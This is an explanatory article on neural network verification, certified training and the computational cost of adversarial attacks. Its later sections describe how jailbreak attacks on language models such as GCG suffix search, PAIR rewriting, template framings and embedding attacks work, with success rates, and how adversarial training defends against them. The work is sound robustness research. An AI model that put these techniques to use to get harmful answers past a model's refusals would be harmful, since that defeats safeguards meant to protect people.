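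Fast methods of proof could be even less accurate. On small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the best lower bound from incomplete verifiers, which don't split cases, was less than half the true minimum ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example. If a network withstood changes of up to 0.1, these verifiers would have proved it robust only to changes smaller than 0.05.

### Proofs and counterexamples in the 2026 competition

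The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives every verifier the same questions and a choice of similarly priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 3,373 questions in 24 main benchmarks. The previous year's competition had 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

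The networks in 2026 ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million, for the image classifier VGG-16. Time limits were 20 seconds per question for a set of small text classifiers, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 and an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. It settled 94% of the questions, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 (37% of its answers) by counterexample. The organisers also entered a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics card. It runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting cases.

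| Benchmark | Questions | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples | SuperSimple: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 47 | 139 | 38 | 54 |
| CORA, small image classifiers | 180 | 127 | 25 | 126 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 127 | 33 | 0 |
| Certified training | 60 | 11 | 27 | 11 | 0 |
| All main benchmarks | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1,007 | 544 |

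SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On the three image benchmarks in the table, it found 170 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 171, so for image classifiers, a sophisticated verifier seems to use its extra computation almost entirely for proofs.

The 37% share depends on which benchmarks researchers propose and which of them the competing teams vote to include, so it doesn't measure how often real models fail. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers removed most images for which simple linear bounds could prove robustness, which explains SuperSimple's lack of proofs there. For a benchmark of vision transformers, another type of image classifier, the designers removed every image on which 100-step PGD with 1,000 restarts found an error.

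Attacks can also expose mistakes in verifiers. Anyone can check a counterexample with one forward pass, but most verifiers don't yet produce a proof that another program could check. If two tools disagree, the competition organisers accept a claimed error only if the counterexample works. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and earn 10 for a correct one. One benchmark includes counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof.

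Rounding errors complicate this check. If a counterexample satisfies the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof.

### Certified training with small boxes

Adversarial training often produces networks that are robust in tests but hard to verify. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) explains this in terms of bounds on the worst-case loss. PGD may miss the worst point within ε, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound. Certified training minimises an upper bound, usually from IBP, which makes the network easier to verify, but the bound is so loose that accuracy suffers. Tighter bounds don't necessarily help, because they make the training problem harder to solve.

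Their method, SABR, uses an attack to decide where to compute the bounds:

1. Run PGD to find a point with a high loss.
2. Choose a box much smaller than the full ε-box, with a radius of λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the small box on PGD's point, then move it just far enough to fit inside the ε-box.
4. Compute interval bounds for the small box and train on the resulting worst-case loss.

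In the one-pixel example, the smallest lead within ε = 1.6 is 1.4, at t = 1.6. IBP on the full range gives a bound of −1, so training would penalise the network for an error it doesn't make. Suppose PGD stops at the wrong end of the range, t = −1.6, where the lead is 1.6. With λ = 0.25, the small box runs from −1.6 to −0.8 and gives a bound of 1.4. This bound equals the true minimum only by coincidence, but the example shows how a small box can correct for some of what PGD misses and still give a less pessimistic bound than the full box.

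In real networks, the benefit can be much larger, because most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the small box doesn't cover every permitted change. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) therefore describes SABR's loss as an unsound approximation. After training, a verifier still has to prove robustness over the full ε-box.

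*CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, includes two related methods, TAPS and STAPS. TAPS runs a separate PGD attack to estimate the bound for each class, so its attacks take more computation with more classes. STAPS does the same within SABR's small box.

The attack takes up most of the computation in small-box training. IBP tracks both the centre and the width of each range, which takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary pass. With ten-step PGD, SABR therefore needs the equivalent of about 12 forward-backward pairs per image, compared with 11 for PGD training and 2 for IBP alone.

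On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports 75.6% clean accuracy for SABR and 57.7% certified accuracy, the share of images that are correctly classified and proven robust. More recent networks in Ladner and colleagues' report do better. They come from MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted combination of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. The table shows what α,β-CROWN could prove with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

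| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network but may be more robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, while the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wide network's undecided images alone took more than 16 days of computing time.

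Certified training still loses a lot of accuracy at larger perturbation budgets. At 8/255, PGD training with weight averaging reached 82.4% clean accuracy and 50.5% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark, well above the 57.2% clean and 35.5% certified accuracy here. The networks differ, and so do the meanings of the robustness figures, since 50.5% is an upper bound on the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy and 35.5% is a lower bound on the certified network's. A developer who needs a guarantee may accept the lower accuracy, but one who only needs good test results probably shouldn't.

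### Why a fast attack is usually enough

When an attack misses an error, it does less harm if a complete verifier runs afterwards than in a test with attacks alone. The miss usually only delays the result, because the verifier can still find the error. But the attack also takes time on every image that turns out to be robust. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, an attack that used 10 of the 100 seconds would have left the verifier less time for each of the 127 images that α,β-CROWN proved robust.

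PGD with a few dozen steps and a few restarts suits this role. Running all of AutoAttack first would add thousands of passes for each robust image, and SuperSimple's results suggest the full suite would find few extra errors on ordinary image classifiers. In small-box training, the attack runs at every update, so it must be as fast as in adversarial training.

A stronger attack is worth running on images that remain undecided when the verifier runs out of time, because finding an adversarial example would settle the result. A minimum-norm attack is the better starting point for finding the smallest harmful change, because each shorter distance it finds narrows the range that the verifier has to search. C&W was used for this in 2017, but DDN or FMN would now give a similar starting distance in far fewer steps.

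## Does the same trade-off hold for language models?

The trade-off holds for training language models, where attacks on a model's internal representation of text need far less computation than searches for actual text. It holds less clearly for testing, because some attacks that need very little computation succeed more often than a short run of a computationally intensive search.

Most research on adversarial attacks against language models concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. A second model usually judges whether an answer is harmful.

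### Why a gradient step doesn't produce text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients for these numbers just as for pixels. But as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes, a gradient step moves an embedding to a point that matches no token, so nobody can type the result into a chatbot.

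An embedding attack changes the model's input embeddings without requiring them to match real tokens. It usually runs PGD on the embeddings and keeps each one within a small distance of its original value. Only someone who can feed embeddings directly into the model can use this attack, such as the developer or a person who has downloaded an open-weight model.

A token search has to find real text. The best-known example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and co-authors introduced in 2023. It adds a short suffix of tokens to the request. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 600,000 ways to change one token and more than 10⁸⁹ possible suffixes. At each step, GCG uses a gradient to shortlist substitutions, tests a few hundred of them with forward passes, and keeps the best. It needs these tests because a gradient poorly predicts the effect of a change as large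 as replacing a token, as with FGSM on images.

Text also has no natural equivalent of ε, since an attacker can usually write almost anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, therefore measures effort in queries, running time and FLOPs. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation, and their number doesn't depend on the hardware. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four.

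### Passes per adversarial example

The first direct cost comparisons date from 2024. That year, *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests, introduced R2D2, a training method based on GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues then introduced CAT, which replaces GCG's token search with an embedding attack, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). The first two rows below give that paper's counts. The last row extends the GCG count to 500 steps, a common length for a test.

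| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack, 10 steps (CAT) | 10 | 10 |
| GCG, 5 steps (R2D2) | 2,565 | 5 |
| GCG, 500 steps | 256,500 | 500 |

A full GCG run takes nearly 13,000 times as many passes as the embedding attack. On images, C&W takes about 9,000 times as many passes as ten-step PGD.

According to *HarmBench*, generating one example with a full GCG run took 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 made 500 updates with eight examples each, so running GCG from scratch every time would have taken about 1,300 card-hours. R2D2 instead used an idea from Free adversarial training. It kept a pool of 180 examples and improved eight of them by five steps at each update, which reduced the total to 128 card-hours.

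Each example still takes 128.5 times as many passes in R2D2 as in CAT, or about 86 times the computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues put the difference for a whole training run at 299 times, but this is probably too high for a comparison with CAT because it uses the total for CAPO, their second method, which makes fewer updates than CAT. It also assumes that R2D2 made 2,000 updates with batches of 256, unlike the run that *HarmBench* describes.

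With the *HarmBench* settings, R2D2's attacks take about 10 million passes, roughly ten times the 1 million or so that CAT takes for 780 updates with batches of 64. Measured training times support this lower ratio. *MixAT* (2025), which combines embedding attacks with rewritten requests, lists 128 card-hours for R2D2 (an estimated $192) and about 13 for CAT (an estimated $20).

### Newer measurements of training

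He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared these methods on language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They included latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the numbers in a middle layer of the network instead of the embeddings. Each cell gives the computation per training step in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), then GCG's success rate against the trained model:

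| Training | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750, 58% | 331, 35% | 162, 19% |
| CAT | 185, 8% | 76, 35% | 32, 19% |
| LAT | 167, 2% | 66, 10% | 29, 14% |
| He and colleagues' method | 140, 15% | 39, 26% | 20, 33% |

R2D2 took 4 to 20 times as much computation per step as CAT but was never more robust to GCG, the attack it trained on. R2D2 might have matched CAT with more rounds, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but those would also have taken more computation.

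Even in LAT, the attack's eight PGD steps take up about two thirds of the computation. He et al. reduced this share by running the attack on a copy of the model without the 25% of neurons that seemed least important in certain layers. On Pythia, this saved about a fifth of the computation per step and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half of the neurons raised the success rate to 89%, because the perturbations no longer worked well on the full model.

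Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single embedding step, the equivalent of FGSM. It gave robustness comparable to that from ten steps, with a slightly greater loss of general ability.

### Testing with a fixed amount of computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared GCG with two attacks that need no gradients. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and a template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made framings. Each attack had at most ten steps. The table shows the computation needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests, followed by the success rate after ten steps:

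| Qwen2.5 model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 TFLOPs, 99% | 16 TFLOPs, 99% | 8 TFLOPs, 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 TFLOPs, 81% | 34 TFLOPs, 97% | 13 TFLOPs, 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 TFLOPs, 73% | 39 TFLOPs, 97% | 23 TFLOPs, 94% |

On the largest model, GCG needed about 18 times as much computation as the templates and succeeded less often. But the test ran GCG for only ten steps, a fiftieth of a typical run, so it shows that GCG is inefficient when computation is limited and doesn't measure how well it does in a full run. *HarmBench* found GCG the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2.

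The exact totals are also uncertain. One check by the judge model should take about 32 TFLOPs by the paper's own formula, more than several of the totals in the table.

A tester can also strengthen an existing attack by generating more answers to the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that a standard GCG run uses less than 0.01% of its FLOPs to generate its single final answer. They shifted part of the computation from searching to generating answers, and counted an attack as successful if any answer was harmful. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same number of FLOPs, and in some cases matched the original success rate with a hundredth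 of the computation.

Beyer and colleagues also found that many common search methods barely change how harmful the answers are. Much of the benefit of a long attack may therefore come from more chances at a harmful answer, and a tester can get those chances with far less computation.

### How the costs grow with model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spam detection. It found that more attack computation steadily raised the success rate at every model size, but that larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training. *HarmBench* similarly found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

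Ehghaghi and colleagues describe larger Qwen2.5 models as more resistant to GCG, because reaching 50% success took 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from model size, since the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and each pass through it takes about 15 times the computation. The search itself grew by only about a third. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance.

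In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with GCG cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer training examples than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they needed more FLOPs.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the developer trains for longer. They plotted attack computation against training computation on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means that doubling the training computation also doubles what the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more computation when the developer doubles training, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation.

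The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Extrapolating from models of up to about 12 billion parameters, Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. They trained models only against attacks that search over tokens, and note that using attacks on internal representations might change the scaling in the developer's favour.

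### Does robustness to embedding attacks carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the same trade-off holds for language models. Their adversarial training improved average robustness to text attacks on every model they tested, across five families. When they trained a Gemma model with the same loss but no attack, its robustness didn't improve, so the perturbations were responsible. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. That comparison used only versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four.

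*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Fu and co-authors that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. A developer could therefore train on short suffixes, which takes less computation, and still gain protection against much longer ones.

The evidence from *MixAT* is less favourable. The paper tests each model with several kinds of attack and counts how many of 40 harmful requests succeed with at least one of them. The table shows results for Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. PAP is an attack that rephrases requests using persuasion techniques. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

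| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The robustness gained from CAT training carried over well to GCG but much less to rewritten requests. The same happened on three larger models. After CAT training, GCG succeeded on at most 12.5% of requests, but at least one of the attacks tested succeeded on 82.5% to 92.5%.

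R2D2 trained on real text and did slightly worse overall, so the weakness isn't specific to embedding attacks. Howe and colleagues found that training on GCG suffixes protected models against another suffix attack, but no model was reliably robust when GCG placed its tokens at the start of the input. Safety training on ordinary language can instead leave models vulnerable to GCG. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests of a Qwen3 model, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% after such training, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

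Results for individual attacks also vary between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, whereas *MixAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both used the first 40 suitable requests from *HarmBench*, so differences in how they ran the attack or trained the CAT model probably matter more than the choice of requests.

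*MixAT* starts half of its embedding attacks from rephrased requests, which takes little extra computation. Training cost about $11, less than CAT's $20, because MixAT made fewer updates. Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training data made training nearly eight times as expensive and reduced the number of successful requests from six to three out of 40. The model also refused more harmless requests, so some of the extra robustness may come from refusing more often.
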